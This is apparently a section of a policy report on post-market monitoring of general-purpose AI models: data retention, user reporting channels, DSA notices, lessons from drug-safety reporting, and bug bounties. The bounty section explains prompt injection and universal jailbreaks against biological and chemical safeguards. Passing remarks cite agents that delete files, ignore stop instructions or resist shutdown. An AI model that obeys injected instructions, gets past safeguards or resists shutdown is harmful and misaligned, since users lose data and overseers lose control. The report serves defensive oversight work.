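### A flagged conversation about a pathogen

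Suppose a user in Europe asks a consumer chatbot how to make a bird flu virus spread more easily between mammals. The company stores all conversations for 30 days. A classifier flags this one, an employee reads it, and the company keeps the flag for two years. These periods are realistic. In 2025, Anthropic's published terms allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven.

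| Step | Best argument for it | Main difficulty | How easy to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all conversations for 30 days | Connects requests made on different days | Includes sensitive data on innocent users | Fairly easy, apart from Article 9 |
| Scan them automatically | Far fewer conversations reach human readers | False alarms | Easy |
| Let an employee read the flagged conversation | Can clear an innocent user | Intrusion into a private exchange | Easy if access is limited |
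| Keep a confirmed flag for two years | Reveals repeated attempts | Length of time and Article 10 | Contested |
| Keep a flag that the reviewer has cleared for two years | Helps to measure errors | The user did nothing wrong | Hard, unless anonymous |

The last two rows matter because of the number of false alarms. At the hypothetical service in the previous section, the first classifier wrongly flagged about 100,000 conversations a day. If the company kept every flag for two years, it would hold about 73 million false ones. If it kept only those that passed the second automated stage, it would hold about 73,000 false ones and 63,000 correct ones. Human review could then remove most of the false ones.

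If the user turned out to be a virology student, the company should delete the flag or remove everything that identifies the student. If the reviewer confirmed a serious attempt, the company could keep a short record of the account, the date, the rule and the decision. It would need another reason to keep the full conversation, such as an appeal against a ban or an investigation into a serious incident.

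The company should also base the two-year period on evidence. Two years is reasonable if its records show that banned users often return after 18 months, but not if almost all of them return within six months.

### The dispute over longer retention

Privacy advocates object that stored conversations can harm people who have done nothing wrong. Users may avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner if they think a stranger could read the question a year later. Stored data can also be used for purposes nobody originally intended. In November 2025, a US court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it over copyright. Developers can reply that these objections apply much less to a small, restricted file of confirmed cases than to large archives.

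The safety argument for longer retention is that some threats take time to become visible, and the relevant records may be deleted before then. This concern underlies the Code's tenth recital. Anthropic's analysis of accounts banned for malicious cyber activity covered a year and would have been impossible if the company had deleted all records after 30 days. Privacy advocates can answer that the analysis required only the banned accounts' records, and that the company can preserve other logs when it receives a warning.

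That answer works for misuse that the company notices within 30 days. It fails if a classifier misses the pathogen conversation and the police contact the company six months later, because the company will have deleted the unflagged log. Only keeping everyone's conversations would reliably prevent this, and that is the form of retention hardest to reconcile with the GDPR. A more defensible option is to keep conversations on a few very dangerous subjects for longer, even when the initial flag is weak, and delete the rest on schedule. The company would then store some innocent virologists' questions for longer than other users' questions, so it would need to define those subjects narrowly and tell users about the rule.

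## Feedback and reports from end users

Usage data show what people typed, but often not what happened to them afterwards. Four of the Code's eleven example methods collect information directly from people: end-user feedback, reporting channels (which may be anonymous), incident forms and dialogue with affected groups. The large signatories make it easy to complain about a particular answer. But someone who wants to report an event, such as a relative's breakdown after weeks of conversations with a chatbot, often has to use a form meant for complaints about content.

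### Buttons inside the product

The simplest way for users to report a problem is to press the thumbs-down button under an answer. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users then choose "Safety or Legal concern" from a list and follow the prompts. A thumbs-down button also starts the reporting process in Anthropic's Claude.

The company usually receives more than the complaint itself. Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* tells users that their feedback includes the conversation and can also include uploaded files and personal content from connected apps. Trained reviewers read the feedback, and Google keeps reviewed feedback for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. According to Google, a report about an answer in its office software also includes the emails and documents that Gemini used as context.

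The earlier conversation matters because an answer that looks harmless by itself may be dangerous given what the user said before. A report can also preserve a conversation that the company would otherwise have deleted. The company can justify keeping a report more easily than a conversation that a classifier flagged, because the user chose to send it. However, attached emails may contain information about people who did not choose to share it. Disconnecting the report from the account protects the user's privacy but makes it harder for reviewers to ask a follow-up question or notice that ten reports came from one person.

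Some feedback contains almost no information. Microsoft's operations teams review feedback on the consumer version of Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). But if a user presses thumbs-down and never clicks "Submit", Microsoft receives only the rating, which doesn't show whether the answer was dangerous or contained a minor factual error.

Feedback from workplaces and schools is especially limited. Microsoft notes that an employer's IT administrator can turn Copilot feedback off entirely. Google lets people with school accounts and some work accounts rate an answer but not add comments or attachments. A lack of detailed reports from schools therefore does not show that pupils have no problems with a developer's model.

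### Channels for people without an account

A person harmed by someone else's use of a model needs a web form or an email address to report the harm, because they have no report button.

OpenAI's *Report Content* is a web form where people provide links to the material and explain what is wrong with it. If they think the material is illegal, OpenAI also asks them to name the specific law if they can. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* says people can report a shared conversation without signing in.

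Anthropic's *Report, block, and remove content from Claude* invites reports from the public as well as users. Anthropic also has a mailbox for safety problems and asks people to include enough detail for its staff to reproduce them. The company may stop processing notices from someone who frequently sends clearly unfounded ones, but only after a warning.

Mistral AI's *How does Mistral comply with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA)?* describes the company's link for reporting illegal or harmful content. Users of xAI's Grok can choose "Report Issue" from a menu or send an email, according to an acceptable use policy that now carries the name SpaceXSI. xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a separate removal process for anyone affected by sexual images that Grok users make or share without consent.

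| Company | Main channels | Reports without an account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Thumbs-down button, web form | Yes, at least for shared conversations |
| Anthropic | Thumbs-down button, report button on shared chats, web forms, safety mailbox | Yes |
| Google (Gemini) | Thumbs-down button, problem report, separate legal report | Feedback and problem reports require signing in |
| Mistral AI | Reporting link, support team | Not specified |
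| xAI | "Report Issue" menu, email, removal process for intimate images | Yes, for people affected by such images |

Even an open reporting form only helps people who know there is something to report. The manipulated images that led the Commission to investigate Grok in January 2026 appeared on a social network, where the people in them could discover them. If such an image stays in a private conversation, the person it shows will probably never know about it. Someone who receives a fraudulent message can see it, but usually can't tell which company's model wrote it.

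### Anonymous reports and incident forms

The Code puts "anonymous" in brackets, so a channel that asks for a name still counts as an example of this method. A thumbs-down report comes from a user's account, so it is not anonymous to the company. OpenAI treats reports made through its web form as confidential, which limits who learns the reporter's name but does not make the report anonymous.

Anonymity matters most to people who have something to lose, such as an employee who discovers that their employer is misusing a model. But it prevents the company that receives the report from asking for missing details. Many whistleblowing systems solve this by giving reporters a case number they can use to return and answer questions anonymously.

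An incident form has a different purpose from a content form. After a serious incident, the Code requires a signatory to tell the authorities, as far as it knows, when the incident began and ended, who suffered what harm, which events led to it and which model was involved. A content form that collects only a link and a short description of an objectionable answer provides little of this. A useful incident form would have fields for what happened, when, to whom, with which product, and whether anyone is still in danger. People should be able to submit it without a link, because a bereaved parent may not have access to their child's account.

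The company also has to read these reports quickly, because the deadline for notifying the authorities starts once it is aware of its model's involvement. If it had left its safety mailbox unread for months, claiming that it was not "aware" of a report sent there would be a poor defence.

### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The DSA creates separate reporting duties. Under Article 16, a hosting service, which stores material for its users, must let anyone notify it electronically of material they consider illegal. Only people who leave contact details are entitled to confirmation that the service received their notice and, later, to its decision and information on how to challenge it.

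These duties apply more clearly to some parts of a chatbot service than to others. A conversation that a user publishes through a link is clearly material the company stores for that user, but an answer in a private chat is a less clear case. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the DSA. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has a broader scope that includes ChatGPT, its search function, customised versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the video generator Sora.

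Article 16 also covers only illegal content. An extreme diet plan for a child can be dangerous without being illegal, and an AI agent that ignores an instruction to stop may produce no content for a moderator to remove. A signatory that relied only on its DSA form would miss both problems.

#### The designation of ChatGPT

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly EU users in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to minors, mental well-being,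 elections and public security.

It is uncertain how far the designation reaches beyond search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the chat interface does not always search the web and that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see a case for treating chat as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If this view prevails, OpenAI will have to examine the effects of ordinary conversations under the DSA as well as the AI Act, and could use the same user reports for both.

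The duty to accept notices does not depend on designation. Mistral AI and Anthropic have reported user numbers below the threshold, and both offer reporting forms.

#### From a notice to the risk assessment

A DSA notice normally leads to a decision about one piece of content or one account. OpenAI's transparency report for 2024 lists possible measures, including disabling a shared link, blocking a search result, restricting a customised chatbot and closing an account. None of these changes the underlying model. OpenAI's help page mentions a "Model Quality team" that may review reported material and add filters to stop ChatGPT relying on unreliable sources, which is closer to the Code's purpose.

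To use notices for post-market monitoring, a company has to look for patterns in them. If 40 people report in one month that a model encouraged them to stop taking medication, moderators could close each case correctly without the staff who assess systemic risk hearing about them. Recording the model version and type of failure for each report would make such patterns much easier to find.

### Evidence on what happens to reports

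There is little public evidence on how often users report harmful AI output or how many of their reports are useful. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes a small audit that tested whether users who submit reports get an answer. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran the audit in September 2025. Its researchers created a ChatGPT account for a fictitious 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When ChatGPT did not readily provide material, they sometimes told it that the material was for a presentation.

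The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's web form and checked the girl's inbox for two weeks. They received one reply, after seven days, which did not identify which report it answered or explain what would happen next. OpenAI's form now tells people they should receive confirmation of their report, and on this evidence the company's practice in 2025 fell well short of that.

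The audit provides less evidence about OpenAI's monitoring than its title might suggest. Its 20 reports came from one account on one day, and OpenAI might have handled them together, so they are closer to a single test than to 20 independent ones. The researchers also could not see whether anyone read the reports or used them to improve the model. The audit did not test whether a real child would have reported anything, and a girl who asked for a 500-calorie diet plan and got one might have been satisfied with the answer.

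OpenAI groups the notices in its published DSA data by the category the reporter chose. Its reviewers sometimes find a different violation or none at all, so these counts do not measure confirmed violations.

Other online platforms also struggle to answer people who submit reports. KPMG compared DSA audit reports for 2024/2025 and found that the duty to notify people of decisions in time, with information on how to contest them, received more negative opinions than any other provision. Auditors gave it a negative opinion in 43% of the reports. This suggests that experience with moderating content is not enough to solve the problem, but the audits cover large platforms and search engines, so they do not show that AI developers do equally badly.

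Appeals against bans give a rough indication of how often people write to an AI company when they have a personal reason to. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, or about one for every 29 bans. Many of the banned accounts may have belonged to people who opened new ones instead of appealing. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans on appeal, equal to about a tenth of the number of appeals, so appeals do reveal mistakes. People who see a harmful answer but lose nothing themselves probably have less reason to write.

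Large developers have the resources to read the user reports they receive. If one in 1,000 EU users of ChatGPT search sent a report each month, OpenAI would receive about 6,200 a day. At five minutes per report, about 65 reviewers working eight hours a day could read them all.

### Which risks users notice

Users are well placed to notice odd behaviour by AI agents. If an agent deletes files, sends an unapproved email or keeps working after being told to stop, its user sees the result and has reason to complain. But the user will probably describe the problem as a bug. Google's feedback menu, for example, includes the reason "Offensive / Unsafe", which does not obviously cover missing files. A company that sends all such complaints to its product team could overlook an early sign of loss of control.

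Harm to mental health is harder for users to report. Someone in a crisis may not recognise that the chatbot is making it worse, and someone who has become dependent on it may give its answers a thumbs-up. Family members, teachers and doctors may notice the harm sooner, which is another reason to accept reports from people without an account.

Users notice clumsy manipulation but are likely to miss manipulation that works. They also see only their own conversations. One person who complains that a model keeps defending a political party may have misread its answers. Similar complaints from hundreds of people who asked different questions would deserve an investigation. If someone uses the model to write propaganda, its readers may not know that AI was involved.

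When people misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the user is often the attacker. An attacker has no reason to report a helpful answer but may well give a refusal a thumbs-down. If the developer trained the model on such ratings without checking them, it could weaken refusals it wants to keep.

### Dialogue with affected groups

In a dialogue, the company approaches people instead of waiting for them to write. Measure 3.1, on gathering general information about a risk, suggests related methods such as interviews, surveys and community consultations, including to learn about effects on vulnerable groups. Participants describe their experiences, usually without providing a conversation log, and the company's researchers or policy staff have to work out what to investigate.

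For example, a developer could meet staff from crisis helplines every three months. If several said that callers increasingly mentioned advice from chatbots, the developer could search its usage data for similar conversations and test whether its latest model gave worse advice than the previous one. Without the meetings, the developer might not have thought to investigate this.

A few meetings cannot show how common a problem is, and the signatory, which decides whom to invite, may prefer organisations that it funds or that rarely criticise it. Dialogue is also harder for outsiders to check than a reporting form, which anyone can test by sending a report. A signatory that relies on dialogue should record whom it consulted, what they said and what it did as a result, so that the AI Office can judge whether the conversations affected the risk assessment.

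## What drug safety reporting shows about collecting user reports

Doctors and patients have sent drug regulators unsolicited reports of suspected side effects since the 1960s. This practice, called spontaneous reporting, is a central part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs the main EU database of these reports. The system uncovers new side effects every year, although most side effects are never reported to a regulator. An AI developer could quickly adopt the statistical methods used to analyse the reports, but it would take much longer to agree a common vocabulary, build a shared database and train reporters, all of which those methods depend on.

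### From a rash to a warning

ICH's *Post-approval safety data*, an international guideline, sets four minimum criteria for a valid report: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. These criteria are easy to meet. According to Oracle's *Minimum Requirement for Electronic Report Generation*, a manual for drug safety software, initials, age or sex can be enough to identify a patient. If a patient breaks out in blisters a week after starting a new antibiotic, her doctor can report the reaction on suspicion alone. This lets people report early, but it also means that many reports describe reactions the drug didn't cause.

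Someone then translates "came out in blisters" into a standard term from MedDRA, the medical dictionary that regulators use, so that a computer can count the case with similar ones from other countries. Because some terms overlap, similar cases can be filed under different terms. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) therefore lets analysts combine two terms if a doctor might not know which to choose for a given patient.

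The coded report goes into EMA's database, EudraVigilance. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious one. Software looks for combinations of drug and reaction that are reported more often than expected, and staff read the reports behind them. A combination that deserves investigation is called a signal, but it is not proof that the drug caused the reaction.

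To judge whether the antibiotic caused the blisters, reviewers check whether the timing fits, whether the blisters healed after the patient stopped taking it, whether they came back if she took it again, and whether an infection could explain them instead. EMA's safety committee assesses the confirmed signals and can recommend a new warning in the product information, a letter to doctors, or a full review that may end in the drug's withdrawal.

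EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) contains the latest figures:

| In 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports on medicines in use | 1,765,581 |
| Reports from European patients and consumers (included above) | 113,300 |
| Potential signals that EMA staff reviewed | 1,201 |
| Confirmed signals that the safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Signals that led to new product information by the end of the year | 26 |

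At the end of 2025, EudraVigilance held about 31.2 million reports on 17.9 million cases. The rows of the table are not successive stages of one process, because national authorities monitor many drugs themselves and some signals come from the scientific literature. Still, there was only about one confirmed signal for every 29,000 reports. About 85% of the confirmed signals were based partly on EudraVigilance data, so the reports were useful even though very few mattered individually.

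### The proportional reporting ratio

Nobody could find a pattern in 1.8 million reports just by reading them. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple statistic for this purpose. It compares how large a share of the reports a particular harm makes up for one product and for all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

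- a is the number of reports of the harm for the product in question.
- b is the number of reports of anything else for that product.
- c is the number of reports of the harm for all other products.
- d is the number of reports of anything else for all other products.

Suppose a database of reports on AI models holds 1,000 reports on model X, 30 of them about a chatbot that encouraged someone's delusions, and 10,000 reports on all other models, 50 of them about the same harm. The harm makes up 3% of the reports on model X and 0.5% of the others, so the PRR is 6. The formula does not include the number of users, so this does not mean that users of model X are six times as likely to suffer the harm.

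Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts differ from what one would expect if the harm and the product were unrelated. Here it is about 79. Researchers still use these thresholds. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a 2026 study of antibiotics, adds a correction for the large number of combinations tested.

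A study in EMA's catalogue instead requires at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR that lies entirely above 1. For model X, the interval runs from about 3.8 to 9.4. With three reports of the harm out of 100, the PRR would still be 6, but the interval would start at about 1.9, so the evidence would be weaker.

Evans and colleagues tested their method on 15 new drugs and found 481 signals, of which 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about. Another 13% probably came from the patients' underlying disease, and 17% needed further evaluation. Reports about chatbots could also confuse an existing illness with harm from the product, because some people may turn to a chatbot when they are already unwell.

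#### How the ratio can mislead

A news story can raise the PRR even if the harm hasn't changed. Suppose a newspaper reports on delusions linked to model X, and 30 more people then report old cases. Model X now has 60 such reports out of 1,030, or 5.8%, and the PRR rises to about 11.7. The table lists this and some other ways reporting can change the result.

| What happens | Reports of the harm on model X | All reports on model X | PRR |
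|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 1,000 | 6 |
| A news story prompts 30 reports of this harm | 60 | 1,030 | About 11.7 |
| General publicity doubles every kind of report on model X | 60 | 2,000 | 6 |
| A billing error prompts 5,000 other complaints | 30 | 6,000 | 1 |
| Other models have the same problem (300 reports out of 10,000) | 30 | 1,000 | 1 |

The billing error completely hides the harm, even though nobody is safer. A developer should therefore separate safety complaints from product complaints before calculating anything.

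The problem in the last row is bigger for AI than for drugs, because developers train their models in similar ways and a harm that all chatbots caused equally would never stand out. A company with only its own reports can compare a model only with its other models, which are even more likely to share the same faults.

EMA's guideline also suggests tracking the number of reports over time, since a change can reveal a faulty batch of a drug or a new pattern of abuse. The AI equivalent would be a jump in complaints just after a model update.

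EMA keeps a list of rare and serious reactions and gives reports of them special attention whatever the statistics show. A signatory could do the same for reports of biological weapons or of an AI agent that resists being shut down, and should not wait for a third case before looking into them.

### What the reports miss

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies compared the side effects researchers found through intensive monitoring with those that reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the results lay between 82% and 98%. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

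Even severe cases can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a condition in which large areas of a patient's skin die and peel off. Only 4% of the 674 cases over six years reached the national reporting programme.

If 94% of cases went unreported, the 30 reports on model X would represent 500 cases. At 82% they would represent about 170, and at 98% they would represent 1,500. Nobody knows what share of chatbot cases goes unreported, so a developer cannot work out from its reports how many people its model has harmed.

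Under-reporting has less effect on the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). If people report one case in 17 for every product, the missing cases roughly cancel out. The ratio becomes misleading when people report a harm more readily for one product than for another, as they do after a news story.

#### A vaccine and a painkiller

Spontaneous reports worked well in 2025 for a live vaccine against chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Reports described older people who needed hospital treatment after vaccination. According to EMA, EudraVigilance data were central to assessing the signal, and the European Commission then triggered a full review. Regulators temporarily stopped vaccination of people aged 65 and over. They lifted the restriction in July, but advised using the vaccine only where there was a significant risk of infection. The problem was fairly easy to notice because people fell seriously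 ill soon after a single injection.

Reports were much less useful for rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. The drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, but many patients who took it were older and had arthritis, and some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. A doctor treating a heart attack therefore had little reason to suspect the painkiller. A clinical trial raised concerns in 2000, and Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial found that heart attacks and strokes were about twice as common with rofecoxib as with a placebo.

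When an AI agent deletes a customer's files, the damage is sudden and the likely cause is obvious, as with the vaccine. A chatbot that slightly worsens depression in many teenagers is like rofecoxib. Depression is common at that age, so parents might never suspect the chatbot, and the company might not see an unusual number of reports.

Medicine could fall back on clinical trials, but AI has few comparable ones. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, calls clinical trials the strongest evidence of medical impact and observes that most trials of harm from health chatbots use people pretending to be patients. He describes one exception with 100 real patients. That would be far too few to detect a small increase in a common problem.

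### Compulsory sources for medical devices

EU rules on medicines and medical devices are stricter than the Code about which information a company must use. Under the EU's medicines directive, a drug company must record every suspected side effect it learns of. It may not refuse a report because of how it arrived, so it must record a patient's email just as it would a doctor's form.

Under the Medical Device Regulation (2017), every manufacturer needs a plan for monitoring its devices after sale. Annex III requires the plan to cover how the manufacturer collects and uses available information, "in particular" from six sources. The table compares these sources with what the Code requires.

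| Source in Annex III | Closest equivalent for an AI model | Must a signatory use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents and corrective actions | Serious incidents | Yes |
| Non-serious incidents and side effects | Incident forms | No, an example only |
| Trend reports on rising numbers of minor incidents | Rising numbers of similar complaints | No, the Code does not name it |
| Specialist literature, databases and registers | Research papers and incident databases | It must review outside sources for serious incidents, but can choose which |
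| Feedback and complaints from users, distributors and importers | Feedback from end users and downstream providers | No, an example only |
| Public information about similar devices | Public information about other developers' models | No, an example only |

If an insulin pump manufacturer ignored complaints from users, an inspector could point to the missing source in its plan. If an AI developer did the same, the AI Office would first have to show that the developer's other sources were inadequate. The device rules still leave room for judgement, since monitoring must be proportionate to the device's risk and Annex III does not prescribe how many complaints a company must analyse or how often.

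Software can be a medical device, so a company that sells diagnostic software built on a language model may have to follow Annex III itself. The company may then collect doctors' complaints that the model's developer never sees.

Requiring companies to search a source does not guarantee useful findings. In a pilot that began in February 2018, some drug companies had to search EudraVigilance for signals concerning selected substances. By the end of 2025, according to EMA, companies had sent 61 separate notifications, of which 13 were valid and one led to a confirmed signal. The EU has now ended the pilot and the notification requirement. One explanation for the low yield is that the authorities were already finding the same problems themselves. Of the 60 confirmed signals in 2025, EMA had validated 33 and national authorities 27.

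In medicine, public officials with no product to sell search the reports for signals. Under the Code, the signatory is responsible for almost all of this work, which should worry anyone who wants to rely on AI developers' own monitoring.

### Where AI differs from medicine

A drug stays chemically the same for decades, so reports from different years are comparable. A developer may replace a model within months, or change its instructions and tools without giving it a new name. Recording the exact version helps, as a batch number does in a vaccine report. But splitting 30 reports among 15 versions leaves two for each, below the usual minimum of three. If the developer combines the reports instead, it may miss a fault in the newest version among reports on the others.

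AI also has no equivalent of MedDRA. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies several competing ways to classify AI incidents, some by cause and others by harm. Reasonable reviewers may file three cases of the same problem under "delusion", "emotional dependence" and "misinformation", and the software will not group them together. A single company could solve this internally with a short list of codes and some training, but other companies would probably choose different codes.

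There is also no common database that every developer must use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains that reports on high-risk AI systems go to national authorities and reports on systemic-risk models go to the AI Office. No one has a mandate to combine or publish them. Existing public incident databases depend largely on news stories and volunteers.

Medicine can also rely on professionals to report harm, but even they report only a small part of the adverse drug reactions they see. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review that strongly linked this underreporting to professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Chatbot users have no training in recognising harm and often don't know where to report it. Reiter expects coverage of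 chatbot incidents to be very uneven because governments do not require reports and most people have not heard of the databases.

Some AI users are also hostile. Attackers don't report the dangerous answers they wanted, and other people may submit false reports to damage a competitor. Thirty invented reports would change the ratio as much as the 30 that followed the news story. A developer can check whether a report matches a real conversation, but this won't catch someone who provoked the answer in order to report it.

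#### What AI developers know that drug makers do not

An AI developer has much better information than a drug company about exposure, meaning how many people use a product and how much. A drug company knows how many packs it has sold but often not who took the tablets. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists usage data for models and applications and incident data as the main information for monitoring after release. Combining the two can lead to a different conclusion than using either alone.

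Suppose all the reports in the earlier example concerned one developer's models. Model X has 20 million users, and the developer's other models have 10 million. The 30 reports of delusions on model X amount to 1.5 per million users, compared with 5 per million for the other models. Model X now looks safer, despite its PRR of 6, which was high because its users reported so few other problems.

This comparison assumes that users of all the models are equally likely to report a problem. The company could test that assumption by searching a sample of conversations for the same harm, if it has the conversations and data protection law allows the search.

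Developers can also investigate causes in a way that doctors cannot, by rerunning a reported conversation 100 times on the same version of the model and counting how often it gives the dangerous answer. That would show what the model tends to do, but not whether its answer caused someone's breakdown. Agents are harder to retest because the websites and files they used may have changed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools.

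Providers still need user reports even when they have usage data. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of faults in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The study concerned the running of the services, so it is only indirect evidence about harm to users. But automated monitoring is probably better at detecting server failures than harm to users' personal lives, such as damage to a marriage.

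### Proposals for an AI equivalent

Researchers have proposed several ways to apply these methods to AI. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a system modeled on the American reporting systems for vaccines and aviation. Individuals would report their experiences with a particular AI system, and analysts would look for patterns across the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a government-run system that collects both compulsory and voluntary reports.

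*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 existing reporting systems and offers the most detailed design. It proposes requiring developers to report a narrow set of severe events and letting users and downstream companies report others voluntarily. Officials could expand the list of compulsory events as they gained experience. Reports would go to existing authorities where possible, so the medical regulator would receive reports of failures in AI medical devices.

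Reports could also improve tests before release. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) gives an example from the United States, where a database of incidents with medical devices revealed failures related to patients' race. The findings contributed to new guidance on whom companies should include in trials. An AI developer could similarly turn reports of dangerous medical advice into test questions for its next model.

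These proposals differ on how much people should have to report. Gailmard and colleagues warn that broad criteria can overwhelm an authority with unimportant reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite others who want developers to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial individually can be serious in total. Narrow criteria seem the better start for compulsory reports to an authority with a small staff. A company can use software to sort the reports it collects internally, so it has much less reason to turn minor ones away.

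*Beyond Training* (2026) is more sceptical about borrowing from other industries. It calls the combined lessons of medicine, finance and aviation "sobering" and finds that each fits AI only in part. It considers aviation the most informative comparison for incident reporting. It cites Chatzipanagiotis, who proposes improving the AI Act's reporting rules by separating reports from liability and creating independent investigators, as aviation does. NASA's voluntary scheme, for example, gives pilots who report a safety problem some protection from penalties.

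This kind of protection would probably lead companies to report more candidly, since they may otherwise fear that their reports will be used against them. It would do little for ordinary chatbot users, who risk no penalty and mostly need a form they can find and a reason to think somebody will read their reports.

The sceptics are right that nobody can simply transfer EudraVigilance to AI, but a signatory could adopt some of its routines, such as coding every safety report and reading the most serious cases individually, without waiting for a new institution. It cannot find out alone whether its model is worse than its competitors', because developers would have to share their reports or an authority would have to collect them.

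## Bug bounties and access for independent evaluators

Unlike most users who report problems, bounty hunters and independent evaluators look for them on purpose, so they can find a weakness in a model before anyone exploits it. A signatory may go without a bug bounty if it has a good reason, but it must give independent evaluators access to its released model. Measure 3.5 sets out the terms of that access in detail and requires the signatory to publish its criteria for selecting evaluators. It is unclear whether any signatory has done so.

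### Software flaws and safeguard failures

An ordinary security bounty pays for reports of software flaws, such as one that lets a customer open another customer's chat history. The company can usually fix the code and check that the flaw is gone. A model-safety bounty pays for reports of safeguard failures, which the company may be unable to fix completely because a slightly different prompt can get past a retrained model or an improved classifier.

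Prompt injection falls somewhere between an ordinary security flaw and a dangerous model output. An attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email, and an AI agent that reads it follows that instruction instead of its user's. The model has failed, but the damage may be an ordinary security breach, such as stolen emails. Developers are more willing to pay for reports of prompt injection than for reports of a chatbot saying something dangerous to the person who asked for it.

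Booth and Woolslayer work for HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies. In *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*, they write that practices such as bug bounties are "no longer optional" for advanced AI. That goes too far, since Measure 3.5 gives bounties only as an example and the bounty clause in Appendix 4.5 concerns network security.

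### How a model-safety bounty works

Suppose a microbiologist wants to test a chatbot's biological safeguards through a bug bounty. The bounty covers only a specified model and specified harms, so she earns nothing for getting the chatbot to write malware. She probably has to apply for an invitation, because the company will want to know who is practising ways to extract weapons advice. The company also has to stop its own systems from banning her account.

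To prove a finding, a researcher usually needs a "universal jailbreak", a single method that gets past the safeguards on a whole set of test questions. One dangerous answer could be luck and would rarely be enough to build a weapon. The company repeats the method and checks whether the answers would really help an attacker. It treats a method as more severe if it works reliably and gets detailed answers to many questions.

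The full reward often goes only to the first person who succeeds, so someone who finds the same method a day later may get nothing. Participants may also have to sign a confidentiality agreement. Keeping the method secret is sensible, but the agreement can also prevent them from saying whether the company ever fixed the problem.

### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

The most informative published results come from Anthropic, which reported in January 2025 that 183 invited participants had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype of its new classifiers, for rewards of up to $15,000. None found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype also refused many harmless requests, so it was not yet fit for ordinary use.

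A few days later, Anthropic opened a more practical version of the system to the public for a week. The 339 participants had to pass eight levels of questions about chemical weapons. Four passed all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Participants defeated this version even though the original had withstood the previous contest, so an unclaimed reward is not proof of safety.

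Anthropic estimated that participants spent about 3,700 hours on the public contest, so the prize money came to about $15 an hour. Most participants received nothing. People evidently take part for other reasons, such as curiosity or reputation. A company that offers a modest reward and receives no reports can't tell whether its safeguards are strong or the best testers were working on something else.

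| Programme | What it pays for | Who can take part | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne (May 2025) | Universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics | Invited testers | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, biological contests (from July 2025) | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of questions | Approved applicants | $25,000 |
| Google, AI bounty (October 2025) | Security flaws and some abuse of AI products | Anyone eligible | $30,000, including bonuses |
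| Microsoft, Copilot bounty (expanded February 2025) | Security flaws in Copilot | Anyone eligible | $30,000 |

OpenAI ran its biological contest first for ChatGPT agent, then for GPT-5, and in April 2026 for GPT-5.5. These contests concerned released products, so they fit post-market monitoring better than Anthropic's tests of safeguards it had not yet deployed. But participants signed agreements that cover their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so outsiders can learn little about the results.

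In March 2026, OpenAI also opened a public safety bounty that covers problems such as the hijacking of AI agents. Testers must show that an attack works at least half the time. General jailbreaks are outside the bounty's scope, but OpenAI runs private contests for some of the more dangerous kinds.

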